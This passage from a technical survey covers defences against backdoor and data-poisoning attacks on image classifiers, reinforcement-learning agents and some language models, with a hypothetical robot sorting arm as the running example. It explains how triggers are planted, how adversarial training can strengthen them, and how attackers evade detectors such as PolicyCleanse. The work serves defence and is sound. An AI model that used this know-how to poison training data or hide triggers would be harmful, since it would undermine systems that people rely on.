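The results reversed when the trigger was a faint picture of Hello Kitty blended into the whole image. Pixel-bounded training with a limit of just 4 levels cut attack success from 98.47% to 4.56%, with 87.17% accuracy. Random noise at similar accuracy left attack success at 56.86%, and spatial training left it at about 80%.

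Gao and colleagues suggest that warping breaks up a small patch, so the network has no stable pattern to associate with the attacker's label. A faint picture spread over the whole image probably survives a slight warp, but small changes in brightness can interfere with it. At the 10% opacity given in the journal version, the Hello Kitty picture could change a pixel by up to about 25 levels, yet brightness changes of at most 4 levels were enough to stop it.

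### Combining the two

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't know whether to train against warping or pixel changes, so Gao and colleagues combined them in what they call composite adversarial training. It first searches for a harmful warp, then for a harmful pixel change to the warped image. Across seven backdoors on CIFAR-10, average attack success fell from 97.24% to 2.44%, and no attack succeeded more than 5.48% of the time, but average accuracy also fell, from 94.41% to 81.60%.

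Neural attention distillation, which repairs a trained network using a small set of clean images, had 88.20% accuracy and a 7.77% attack success rate in the same comparison. A defender who has clean images might well prefer it. Anti-backdoor learning, like composite training, needs no clean data. Its accuracy was roughly the same as composite training's, but its average attack success rate was 61.16%.

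On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, composite training did less well. The average attack success rate was 5.46%, but accuracy dropped from 75.89% to 56.18%. A random pattern blended over the whole image still succeeded 22.88% of the time. Two competing defences reduced that attack's success rate to below 1% with slightly higher accuracy, so although composite training is the most consistent of these methods, it is not the best against every trigger.

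The amount of poison also matters. When Gao and colleagues raised the share of patched images to 5% and 10% in the journal version, composite training greatly reduced the attack but did not eliminate it. They argue that attackers will rarely control so much data, but at least one published robot attack, the physical-object attack on VLA models, poisoned 10%. The journal version also adds a trigger made of faint stripes across the whole image, and this was the only attack whose success rate stayed above 10%.

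Mixing random and adversarial alteration in a ratio of one to nine recovered one or two percentage points of the lost accuracy and hardly affected attack success. With 40% random alteration, most of the protection disappeared.

Gao and colleagues also designed an attack for an opponent who knows about the defence, and it succeeded less than 3% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, because the same attack succeeded only 48.68% of the time against a network with no defence, and a better attack might succeed more often. They also tested it on pixel-bounded training, not on the composite method.

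### How adversarial training can strengthen a backdoor

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that adversarial training made backdoor attacks more successful. They put a small sticker on 5% of the training images, all from the class the attacker wanted the network to predict, and left the labels correct. They then trained one network normally and another with pixel-bounded adversarial training. Attack success rose from 64.1% with normal training to 99.9% with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, from 3.9% to 65.4% on ImageNet, and from 17.2% to 67.2% on handwritten digits.

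Adversarial training also let the attacker succeed with less poisoned data. With stickers on 1% of the CIFAR-10 images, the attack succeeded 15.2% of the time on the normally trained network and 88.9% on the adversarially trained one.

Weng and colleagues think this happens because adversarial training makes the network rely less on faint patterns that a small pixel change could destroy, and more on bold, stable features. A sticker is such a feature, and because it appears only on images of one class, it predicts that class very well. Maps of which pixels influenced the predictions support this explanation. But a much subtler trigger, which removes the blue from a small region, also became more effective on CIFAR-10, from 33.5% to 72.4%, and that fits the explanation less well.

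The meta-reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), the conference that published the paper, preferred the narrower claim that adversarially trained networks use different features, which makes them more likely to pick up triggers that agree with the labels. On this reading, the finding doesn't show that protection against one threat must always weaken protection against the other.

The size of the changes made to the images explains some of the conflict with Gao and colleagues. Weng and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 experiment allowed changes of 8 brightness levels. Gao and colleagues saw the same harmful effect up to about 12 levels, with more adversarial training leading to more successful attacks. They saw the benefit only at 16 levels, and concluded that the earlier study was incomplete because it had ignored the size of the changes.

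That criticism isn't entirely fair, because Weng and colleagues did test a budget of 16 levels on CIFAR-10 in their supplementary material. The attack still succeeded 100% of the time, and accuracy fell to 62.8%. The two experiments used different networks, and Weng and colleagues poisoned 5% of the data, compared with 0.5% in the other experiment. The heavier poisoning seems more likely to explain the different outcome, but neither study varied it alone at this budget. The type of alteration matters more for a defender, since spatial training stopped the small patch with a much smaller loss of accuracy.

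For the sorting arm, the danger is that the engineers add standard pixel-bounded training for another reason, such as protecting the camera from small malicious changes, and assume that it also helps with backdoors. A tape measure on the bench changes many pixels by far more than a limit of 8 levels allows. Correct labels wouldn't rule out the problem, because the red-square attack on the racing game left every action label correct, as Weng and colleagues' attack did.

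Weng and colleagues did find that adversarial training made it easier to search the finished network for its trigger and then train the backdoor out. After this procedure, a attack using a complicated trigger on CIFAR-10 succeeded 1.2% of the time in the adversarially trained network and 39.3% of the time in the normal one. But the two networks had faced different attacks, one with correct labels and one with false labels, so adversarial training may not explain the whole difference.

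### When the training loss gives the attacker away

Adversarial training can also reveal that something is wrong with the data. Manoj and Blum (2021) prove in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* that, under certain conditions, a learner who minimises the robust loss will either get a classifier that resists the backdoor or find that the loss stays too high and reject the dataset. The robust loss is the share of examples that an allowed alteration can make the classifier get wrong. The allowed alterations must include the trigger without changing any example's true class. The learner also needs enough data and must be able to find the minimum.

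Suppose an attacker draws a faint X on some images of the digit 3 and labels them 0, while the ordinary 3s in the dataset keep their correct label. Adding an X is one of the allowed alterations, so the classifier can only achieve a low robust loss on the ordinary 3s if it classifies a 3 with an X as a 3. To fit the poisoned examples, it must classify the same image as a 0. It can't do both, so the loss stays high.

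Manoj and Blum tested this on handwritten digits with a trigger small enough to fall within the allowed changes. With ordinary training, the backdoor worked essentially every time at every level of poisoning. Adversarial training gave these results when the attacker's label was 0:

| Share of training data poisoned | 0% | 5% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust loss on training data | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
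| Attack success | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 5% |

The classifier's error rate on the training data, with no alterations added, rose almost one-for-one with the share of poisoned data, from 2% with no poison to 7% with 5% poisoned and 22% with 20% poisoned. It had learned the correctly labelled examples but not the false labels, as a defender would want, so the mislabelled examples counted as errors.

Weng and colleagues had used the same pixel limit on the same digits and found that the attack got stronger. Their poisoned images had correct labels, so the data contained no contradictions. A sticker can also change a pixel by more than the limit, and the training doesn't cover such changes. The warning sign is therefore most useful against mislabelled data and triggers that the defender has thought to simulate.

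This check is also fairly insensitive. With 5% of the data poisoned, the robust loss was only 0.04 above its normal value, and sampling alone could move the estimate by about 0.02. The check would not detect the 0.5% poisoning that Gao and colleagues used for their checkerboard. The defender also needs to know what the loss should be on clean data, and Manoj and Blum knew this only because they had a clean copy of the data.

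The sorting arm's engineers wouldn't have a clean copy, and their loss would never get close to zero, because two honest demonstrators can move the same part along different paths. They could compare contributors instead. If the loss with simulated objects in view stays high on one contributor's demonstrations but falls on everyone else's, that contributor's recordings are worth inspecting, though the cause might be an unusual but honest way of steering the arm.

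### Later defences and the missing robot version

The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) still lists spatial and combined adversarial training among the defences for image classifiers, as ways to suppress certain patch and transformation triggers. But much of the later work on protecting a model during training takes a different approach. Most of the methods that *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) reviews try to separate poisoned examples from clean ones, using clues such as how quickly the network learns them. Anti-backdoor learning is an early example.

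Poisoned images with correct labels remain difficult for this approach. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) notes that existing methods that don't use clean data struggle with them. *Checkerboard* (2026) tested such an attack on image classifiers against 19 defences, and none consistently removed the backdoor without substantially reducing performance.

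The recent methods most similar to poison immunity are for language models. In *BadLLM-TG* (2026), a large language model invents triggers and inserts them into a dataset. The defender then trains a smaller text classifier on the original and altered sentences, and each altered sentence keeps its original label. The method replaces the search over pixels with a generator that can produce fluent text, which is useful because a small numerical change to a word usually doesn't produce another word.

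*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) has the defender plant backdoors on purpose. The defender adds several known triggers to the training data, each with its own unwanted response, so that the model comes to represent them and the attacker's trigger in a similar way. A second round of training, on a small set of examples that people have checked, raises the probability of the proper response to each of the defender's triggers and lowers the probability of the unwanted one. If the model handles all the triggers through a shared mechanism, this should disable the attacker's backdoor too. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) and *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) aim for the same effect in language models with unknown triggers. On a robot, the second round could fail and leave the policy with several backdoors instead of one.

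Nobody appears to have published a robot version of poison immunity or composite adversarial training. The nearest robot defence, by Fu and colleagues, alters the camera image while the robot is running and does not retrain the policy. It is therefore unclear how well the classifier results would transfer to robot policies, or how much the training would reduce a physical robot's performance.

Spatial training in particular would need changes. A warped photograph of a dog can still be labelled "dog", but the sorting arm uses the image to work out where to reach. If its camera covers 60 centimetres of bench with 224 pixels, a warp that moves the metal part by four pixels makes it appear about a centimetre from its real position. Training on the demonstrated action would then teach the arm to miss. The engineers could correct the target action for the apparent shift, or warp only the background,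 which would still distort a tape measure lying beside the tray but leave the part where the demonstrator saw it.

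## Searching a finished model for a trigger and training against it

Engineers who bought the sorting arm with its policy installed have a small set of clean runs from their own bench, but any backdoor is already in the weights. One group of defences searches for an input change that makes the finished model fail, then trains the model to give the correct output despite that change. Researchers developed these defences on image classifiers, where the attacker usually wants the model to assign triggered images to one class, called the target class.

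### Reconstructing the trigger, then training against it

*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, searches for a trigger and trains against it in two stages. The method relies on the fact that a backdoor acts as a shortcut. Making a clean classifier label every road sign as a speed limit takes a large change to each picture, but a small sticker is enough if the classifier has a backdoor. A class that is unusually easy to reach may therefore be the target of a backdoor.

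Their search describes a trigger by a pattern $\Delta$ of pixel colours and a mask $m$, with values from 0 to 1, that sets how far the pattern replaces each pixel:

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta$$

For each class $y_t$, the search looks for the smallest mask that sends clean images to that class:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{loss}\big(f(x'_i),\,y_t\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

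Here $|m|$ is the sum of the mask's values, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search favours a small mask. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that more than 99% of the images are still classified as $y_t$. They then flag any class whose mask is abnormally small compared with the others. This test flagged the attacker's class in all six backdoored networks they tried, and it flagged no class in the clean versions. It also wrongly flagged 23 classes in a backdoored face-recognition network with 1,283 people.

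The second stage retrains the network for a single pass. In most cases the training set was a tenth of the original training images, all correctly labeled, with the reconstructed trigger added to a fifth of those. Attack success fell from at least 97% to at most 6.7% in all six networks, and accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. Retraining on clean images alone left attack success above 93% in the four networks with poisoned training data. It worked much better on the other two, where the attacker had built the backdoor around a few chosen neurons.

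The reconstruction can be quite inaccurate and still be useful. In one of those last two networks, the real trigger covered 3,481 pixels, while the reconstructed mask summed to 311 and was in a different part of the image. Training against it still cut attack success from 99.9% to 3.7%.

In the road-sign network, looking for an unusually small mask no longer exposed the attacker's class once the trigger covered more than about a fifth of the image, or once more than 8 of the 43 classes had backdoors. When nine different triggers led to the same class, one round of search and retraining removed only one of them, though three rounds brought the success rate of all nine below 5%. The search also takes longer with more classes. It took 5.2 hours for the face network's 1,283 classes, or 1.3 hours when Wang and colleagues dropped unpromising classes early.

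### One change shared by every input

*Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduces Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (I-BAU), which combines the two stages in one objective that doesn't require a guess at the target class.

Suppose the defender knew the trigger and could write it as a change $\delta$ to the pixels. They would add $\delta$ to each clean input $x_i$ and minimise the average loss against the correct label $y_i$. Since they don't know $\delta$, they prepare for the most damaging change up to some size $C$:

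$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

Here the maximum is outside the sum, so one $\delta$ has to work on all $n$ inputs. This makes $\delta$ a universal perturbation. It resembles a planted trigger more closely than the perturbations in ordinary adversarial training do, where the maximum is inside the sum and each input gets its own $\delta$.

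A shared change can never raise the average loss more than separate changes can:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\frac{1}{n}\sum_i L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i\big)\ \le\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le C} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big)$$

This is because the separate searches could all return the same change. The model therefore has less to resist, which should make clean performance easier to preserve.

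### Two frames in which separate changes cancel

One way to look for a shared change is to find a damaging change for each input and add them up. Zeng and colleagues note that an existing algorithm for universal perturbations works this way, and that the individual changes can cancel each other out.

Here is an invented example. Two camera frames each show a metal part, dull in frame 1 and shiny in frame 2. The policy scores each bin and picks the higher score, and the left bin is correct for both frames. The defender can change the brightness by $a$ and the strength of a green pattern by $b$, with a total change $|a|+|b|$ of at most 1. The left bin's lead over the right bin is

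$$\text{frame 1: } 2-4a-3b \qquad\qquad \text{frame 2: } 2+4a-3b$$

The arm picks the wrong bin when the lead is negative. With the usual classification loss, $\log(1+e^{-\text{lead}})$, the possible changes compare as follows:

| Change | Lead in frame 1 | Lead in frame 2 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 0.13 |
| Separate: $a=1$ for frame 1, $a=-1$ for frame 2 | −2 | −2 | 2.13 |
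| Sum of the separate changes: $a=0$, $b=0$ | 2 | 2 | 0.13 |
| Shared brightness: $a=1$ for both | −2 | 6 | 1.06 |
| Shared pattern: $b=1$ for both | −1 | −1 | 1.31 |

When each frame is searched separately, the worst change is brightening for frame 1 and darkening for frame 2. These changes cancel when added together, so the arm sorts both parts correctly. Neither search picks the green pattern, because a change in brightness does more damage to a single frame. A search on the average loss over both frames does pick it, because it misdirects the arm in both. If the green pattern is the attacker's trigger, training against it weakens the backdoor, but training against the sum of the two brightness changes has no effect.

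### Following the trigger as the model changes

Zeng and colleagues first alternated between building a universal perturbation with the existing algorithm and training the model against it. Over 20 runs on a CIFAR-10 classifier with a patch backdoor, attack success varied widely from run to run, and within a run it mostly fell slowly and erratically.

They give two reasons. One is the cancellation just described. The other is that plain alternation treats the trigger as fixed while it updates the weights, although the most damaging trigger depends on those weights. Write $H(\delta,\theta)$ for the average loss and $\delta(\theta)$ for the change that the search finds on a model with weights $\theta$. By the chain rule, the full gradient of the loss is

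$$\nabla_\theta\, H\big(\delta(\theta),\theta\big) = \underbrace{\frac{\partial H}{\partial\theta}}_{\text{trigger held fixed}} + \underbrace{\Big(\frac{\partial\delta}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial H}{\partial\delta}}_{\text{trigger shifts with the weights}}$$

Plain alternation uses only the first term. At an exact maximum the second term is zero, because a tiny shift in the best trigger doesn't change the loss. In practice the search stops early, so the second term matters. Zeng and colleagues estimate how the trigger shifts from the second derivatives of the loss:

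$$\frac{\partial\delta}{\partial\theta} = -\Big(\frac{\partial^2 H}{\partial\delta^2}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 H}{\partial\delta\,\partial\theta}$$

They call the resulting full gradient the implicit hypergradient. Strictly, the formula for the shift holds only where the search has converged, and there the correction is zero. Using the formula before convergence is an approximation, supported mainly by the method's success in experiments.

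One round of I-BAU goes like this:

1. Start with $\delta$ at zero. Hold the weights fixed and adjust $\delta$ in small steps to raise the average loss on the clean images, keeping its size within $C$.
2. Estimate how $\delta$ would shift if the weights changed. Inverting the full matrix of second derivatives would be very expensive, so an iterative solver approximates the result, usually in five steps.
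3. Add this correction to the ordinary gradient and update the weights.
4. Discard $\delta$ and search again on the updated model.

On the same patch backdoor, a single round of I-BAU could be enough to stop the attack, and attack success fell more smoothly. But I-BAU both optimises the shared change directly and adds the correction, so the comparison doesn't show how much the correction contributed.

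The correction also can't account for a switch to a completely different trigger. In the two-frame example, once training has reduced the green pattern's effect from 3 to about 2.6, brightness replaces it as the most damaging shared change. The defender can find this new change only by searching again, which is why step 4 starts from zero.

### Eleven attacks, 100 images and seven seconds

Zeng and colleagues tested I-BAU on eleven backdoor attacks. Seven used fixed patterns, including a white square, a blended Hello Kitty picture and several that were nearly invisible, and poisoned 20% of the training data. The defender had 5,000 clean images. On CIFAR-10, attack success fell from at least 98% to between 3% and 18%, where random guessing would give 10%, and accuracy fell by one to three points. On German road signs, attack success fell to about 5% or less, and accuracy rose slightly.

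The other four attacks don't fit the assumption that the attacker adds a fixed pattern to the pixels of the training images. One warps the image and another generates a different pattern for each image. I-BAU reduced the success rates of these two from over 99% to about 10%. It also worked when the attacker replaced the whole image with a Hello Kitty picture or hid the trigger's influence in faint changes to the training images.

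I-BAU needed more rounds when one model had seven triggers, each leading to a different class. On CIFAR-10, it took over 200 rounds to reduce average attack success to 13%, and accuracy dropped from 86.0% to 77.4%.

Zeng and colleagues varied the number of clean CIFAR-10 images to see how few would suffice. With only 100, I-BAU reduced attack success from 99.96% to 4.0%, but accuracy fell from 84.9% to 76.9%. Neural Cleanse left attack success at 99.9%. With 2,500 images, I-BAU's accuracy was 82.2%. This test used a single trigger, a watermark optimised to excite particular neurons. Zeng and colleagues observe elsewhere that I-BAU finds such triggers more easily, so the result may not hold when the trigger is an ordinary object.

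I-BAU took an average of 6.8 seconds to bring attack success below 20% on CIFAR-10, compared with 45.3 seconds for the fastest competing method and 385 seconds for Neural Cleanse. That makes it about seven times as fast as its closest rival, so the abstract's figure of more than thirteen times is too high. A real defender would run I-BAU for longer, because without the trigger they can't tell when attack success has dropped below 20%.

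The same problem affects every choice of settings. For most of the CIFAR-10 results, Zeng and colleagues stopped I-BAU when its accuracy matched the best competing defence's. They also used a much smaller learning rate against the warping attack than against most other attacks.

### Harder backdoors, and backdoors that come back

I-BAU did less well in later tests. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, ran it on eight attacks against a larger CIFAR-10 classifier, using 2,500 clean images. They compared it with Neural Cleanse and their own method, BI-BAU (Blind Inversion-Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning). The table gives attack success for five attacks and the averages for all eight.

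| Trigger | No defence | Neural Cleanse | I-BAU | BI-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.7% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Blended picture | 100% | 0.0% | 46.4% | 0.2% |
| Reflection | 99.3% | 18.3% | 12.3% | 4.1% |
| Stripes, labels correct | 99.4% | 99.6% | 93.6% | 0.5% |
| Optimised pattern, labels correct | 99.8% | 80.9% | 99.7% | 2.2% |
| Average attack success, all eight | 99.6% | 28.1% | 33.8% | 1.4% |
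| Average clean accuracy | 89.9% | 89.2% | 86.8% | 85.6% |

Neural Cleanse and I-BAU both failed against the two attacks that left the training labels correct. In such attacks, the trigger becomes entangled with genuine features of the target class, so it is hard to remove the trigger without damaging those features.

BI-BAU puts stricter conditions on the altered images used for training. An ideal altered image would fool the backdoored model but still be classified correctly by a model that never had the backdoor, which rules out changes that destroy the picture. The defender has no such clean model, so the method substitutes the partly repaired one and alternates between improving the images and improving the model. Its weight updates protect the weights that matter most for clean images and encourage change in those that matter for the altered ones.

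Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the backdoor would return when they fine-tuned repaired models for a few epochs on data containing a few poisoned examples. Models that had never had a backdoor resisted this, but many repaired ones did not. For models repaired with SAU, an earlier adversarial method, average attack success over ten attacks rose from 10.8% after repair to 77.7% after the fine-tuning. With BI-BAU it rose from 3.9% to 12.5%, close to the 10.0% reached by a defender who had trained against the real triggers. A repaired policy for the sorting arm that looks safe could become dangerous again if the engineers later fine-tune it on shared demonstrations that include a few frames from the same attacker.

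This protection can greatly reduce accuracy. Against attacks that Zhu and colleagues designed to entangle the trigger even more closely with the target class, BI-BAU kept attack success at about 6%, but accuracy fell from 92.4% to 74.8%.

### Confining the repair to small added matrices

Most of these methods can change every weight in the model, which gives them many ways to damage it. Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, freeze the original weights and train a small addition. For a weight matrix $W$, the repaired layer uses

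$$W + \Delta W,\qquad \Delta W = BA$$

$B$ is a tall, narrow matrix and $A$ a short, wide one, so together they have far fewer entries than $W$. This is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large models with fewer computing resources. In the main experiments, the smaller dimension of each matrix is eight, and the repair trains about 8,000 to 16,000 numbers instead of millions.

The method first uses these small matrices to find the target class. It trains a temporary pair toward each class in turn, then measures the size of the resulting $\Delta W$ and how closely it aligns with $W$. If the model already has a shortcut to a class, a small, well-aligned change is enough to steer inputs to it. With 20% of the training data poisoned, the top-ranked class was the attacker's target in 86.7% of cases.

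Next, it reconstructs a trigger for that class with a mask and pattern, as Neural Cleanse does. If the mask is compact, it puts the trigger on clean images, keeps their true labels, and trains only $A$ and $B$. If the mask spreads over most of the image, it briefly fine-tunes on clean data instead.

Across four image datasets, this left average attack success at 19.9% and clean accuracy at 78.2%. I-BAU reduced attack success to 8.3%, but with only 54.6% accuracy. These averages include only models whose target class the method had identified correctly, so they overstate how well the full process works. With 1% of the data poisoned, the method included the right class among its candidates only 42% of the time.

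Zhu and colleagues found that I-BAU kept most of its accuracy but left several backdoors in place, while Arazzi and Nocera found nearly the opposite. The two tests used different networks, datasets and settings, but the results suggest that I-BAU is sensitive to how aggressively the defender applies it. This matters most if the model was already clean. On clean CIFAR-10 models, I-BAU and another full-model defence lowered accuracy by 20 to 31 points on average. The LoRA method left three-quarters of clean models unchanged and lowered accuracy on the rest by an average of 2.7 points.

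### From image classes to robot actions

None of these evaluations used a robot policy, so the problems and remedies below are inferences from how the methods work, not test results.

Neural Cleanse and the LoRA method search for a trigger once per target class, but a robot that outputs continuous actions has no classes. The sorting arm outputs seven numbers, and even if each could take only ten values, there would be ten million possible actions to check. The engineers could instead list a few outcomes, such as "moves toward the right bin", "opens the gripper" and "stops", and look for an unusually small trigger for each. This would miss a trigger for any outcome that isn't on the list.

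I-BAU transfers more easily because it only needs the correct output. The engineers could replace the classification loss with the squared distance between the policy's action and the correct one. But averaging over separate frames doesn't capture how errors build up over a run. In a run of 150 frames, one trigger might make the arm jerk 5 centimetres off course in a single frame, while another pushes it 2 millimetres toward the wrong bin in every frame. The average squared error is about 0.17 square centimetres for the jerk and 0.04 for the drift, so the search would select the jerk, even though the drift would move the arm 30 centimetres if nothing corrected it.

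The search would have to run the policy through whole episodes with the trigger present and score where the arm ends up. That requires a simulator and far more computation, and the gradient may be noisy or unavailable when the arm touches things. BIRD and SHINE, two defences for reinforcement-learning policies, deal with agents that act over many steps.

A limit on $\|\delta\|$ is also a poor fit for physical objects. The usual norm is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. By this measure, turning black pixels white over 1% of a frame is as large a change as shifting every pixel in the frame by 10% of the brightness range. A limit loose enough to include the tape measure therefore also allows many image-wide patterns that no object on the bench could produce. Even models without a backdoor are vulnerable to some of these patterns, so the search may keep finding them and never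 find the tape measure.

Zeng and colleagues found that a loose limit did little harm to accuracy on road signs. This is less reassuring for a robot, because a change that leaves a sign recognisable can still hide a part's exact position.

Nor can a single $\delta$ represent an object that moves across a wrist camera's picture. The engineers could share the object between frames instead of the pixels:

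$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\varphi\in\Phi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(\pi_\theta(R(x_i,\varphi)),\,a_i\big)$$

Here $\varphi$ describes an object's shape, colour and place on the bench, $\Phi$ is the set of objects to consider, and $R$ draws the object into frame $x_i$ from the camera's viewpoint. The correct action $a_i$ may differ from the demonstrated one if the object is in the way. This search is harder than adjusting pixels, and Geiping and colleagues' experience with optimised patches suggests checking it against randomly chosen objects. One could instead search the model's internal activations, which doesn't require describing the object.

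The engineers may also have less clean data than they think. Zeng and colleagues prove, for linear classifiers, a bound on the gap between performance on the clean set and on new inputs. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of clean examples, so four times as many examples halve it. The proof assumes that the examples are independent. Unlike a hundred CIFAR-10 images, a hundred consecutive frames from the sorting arm may all show the same metal part moving to the same bin. A hundred short runs with different parts, positions and lighting would be a much better clean set than a few long recordings with thousands of frames.

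## Finding and removing triggers in reinforcement-learning policies

I-BAU doesn't apply directly to a policy trained by reinforcement learning, because there are no demonstrated actions to train toward. The defender can use the reward instead. If the sorting arm scores 2 points out of 10 in a run, something went wrong, whatever the attacker wanted. The defender can search for inputs that make the reward collapse, then train the policy with those inputs present until the reward recovers.

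The search has to play out whole episodes, because the damage may come many steps after the trigger has disappeared.

*BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) describes backdoors of this kind in policies that control simulated bodies in two-player games. In one game, two humanoids or two four-legged "ants" race past each other to opposite finish lines. The trigger is the opponent standing still for a few steps. The researchers trained one policy to win and another to lose as fast as possible, then trained a single network to imitate both and switch to losing after the trigger. The network has a memory, so it keeps failing after the opponent starts moving again. In the humanoid race, the trigger cut the victim's win rate from 47.1% to 9.9%. The victim also lost less often, because 69.3% of the triggered races ended in a tie.

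### Why more normal practice isn't enough

The remedy that takes the fewest resources is to keep training the agent on ordinary episodes. Wang and colleagues tried this with 1,000 such episodes and 200 training epochs. The table gives the victim's win rates.

| Game | No trigger | Trigger | Trigger, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, ants | 49.9% | 23.8% | 39.0% |
| Race, humanoids | 47.1% | 9.9% | 5.0% |
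| Blocking game, humanoids | 49.9% | 17.0% | 23.8% |
| Sumo, humanoids | 28.1% | 10.9% | 22.5% |

Another 500 epochs of training changed these win rates by only about 1%, so improvement had nearly stopped while the backdoor still worked. Wang and colleagues suspect that this training strengthens the winning behaviour but leaves the losing behaviour in place, because the trigger rarely occurs in normal play.

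Chen, Guo and colleagues, in *BIRD*, found even less benefit from fine-tuning. It left the triggered win rate at about 22% in their version of the ant race. In the video game Breakout, it raised the triggered score from 8.0 to 10.6, while the same agents scored 298 without the trigger.

*UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies action-level backdoors, in which each trigger makes the agent take one particular action instead of switching it to a different policy. The paper reports that two conventional defences were ineffective against these backdoors and attributes this to the instability of reinforcement learning.

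### Searching through an opponent's moves

The next step is to find the trigger and include it in the adversarial training. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) does this for competitive games. The defender must be able to run the suspect agent in its environment and see the rewards, but doesn't need triggered episodes or access to the original training.

The method freezes the suspect agent and trains an opponent to make it fail. In each episode, the opponent acts for $N$ steps (40 for ants, 10 for humanoids), then stays idle for another 50 while the defender adds up the suspect's reward. The wait is necessary because a triggered agent's reward only becomes clearly abnormal after about 40 steps. The opponent's objective is

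$$\max_{\theta_S}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t R_T^{(t)} + \gamma^N R_S^{(N)}\Big]$$

Here $\theta_S$ are the opponent's parameters, $R_T^{(t)}$ is the suspect's reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor just below 1. The final term $R_S^{(N)}$ is a large bonus if the suspect collapses while the opponent is idle, and an equally large penalty if it doesn't. Collapsing means falling over for humanoids and, for ants, getting a reward far below what the suspect earns against an idle opponent.

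A trigger may work from some starting positions but not others, so Guo and colleagues repeat the search from many random starts. They tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each combination of body and game, and classified all of them correctly. But a single search often fails, and in the hardest cases it succeeded from only 11.6% of starts for ants and 36.6% for humanoids. At 11.6%, a defender would need about 38 independent searches for a 99% chance of at least one success, although three starts were enough in one of their tests. A full search took about six hours.

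The moves it finds don't always look like the attacker's trigger, but they have a similar effect on the agent's reward. To remove the backdoor, the defender takes the episodes in which the agent failed and replaces its actions with better ones. From the state at step $n$, the replacement is the action that leads to the most reward afterwards:

$$\hat a^{(n)} = \arg\max_{a^{(n)}}\ \sum_{t=n}^{\infty}\gamma^t R_T^{(t)}$$

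The agent then learns by behaviour cloning from a mixture of repaired and normal episodes. In effect, the method uses the reward to produce the correct labels that adversarial training needs. In every game, its win rate was at least 3% higher than that of Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning.

An attacker who knows about the search can evade it by making the agent fail more slowly. This evasion worked in all four games, but the slower attack was much less effective, and in three games the agent did about as well as a clean one. The agent also took 14% to 59% more steps to fail, which gives a person more time to notice.

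*Plan2Cleanse* replaces the trained opponent with a tree search. Starting from one state, it tries different sequences of opponent moves in a simulator, scores each by how much reward the suspect policy loses, and uses more of its trials to extend the most damaging ones. When moves are continuous, it divides the range of possible moves into regions around those it has already tried, and often samples from the region around the most damaging move.

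With at most 1,000 episodes per start, the tree search found a trigger from 99.7% of starts for humanoids and 94.6% for ants, compared with 60.9% and 59.5% for PolicyCleanse. Random moves found one from 58.6% of starts for ants, so PolicyCleanse's trained opponent was hardly better than chance there within this limit. On a simulated wireless network with a backdoor that seldom responded to its trigger, the tree search had a success rate of 73.5%, against 12.1% for PolicyCleanse. The tree search can still miss rare triggers, and the paper that introduced it suggests repeating the search from different random starts.

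When an opponent's move comes close to a known trigger, *Plan2Cleanse* simulates several possible responses and chooses the one with the highest predicted reward, without retraining the agent. This raised the humanoid's win rate under the trigger from 34.7% to 53.3%, compared with 39.7% for PolicyCleanse's retraining. For ants, retraining did better, with 40.3% against 31.3%. Each replanned humanoid action took about 2,000 simulated steps, so a real arm would need a fast and fairly accurate simulator running beside it. The paper suggests that the replanning results could also guide retraining, but leaves this to future work.

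### Using the policy's own reward predictions

Many reinforcement-learning agents come with a value network, which predicts how much reward will follow from the current situation. BIRD uses this network to look for the trigger. To plant the backdoor, the attacker gave the agent a very high false reward for taking the bad action when the trigger was present. The value network learned from the same false rewards, so it predicts a very high reward whenever the trigger appears.

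The defender therefore searches for a change $\Delta$ to the observation that raises the prediction. Simplified, the objective is

$$\max_{\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[Q_\pi(s+\Delta,\ \pi(s+\Delta))\big] - \lambda_1\|\Delta\|_1 - \lambda_2 D(\Delta)$$

Here $s$ is an observation, $\pi$ is the policy, and $Q_\pi$ is the value network's prediction for the action that $\pi$ chooses. The penalties favour changes that are small (measured by $\|\Delta\|_1$) and smooth (measured by $D$, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels). They suit the compact patches that researchers have mostly used against video-game agents, but would make it harder to find a trigger scattered over the image.

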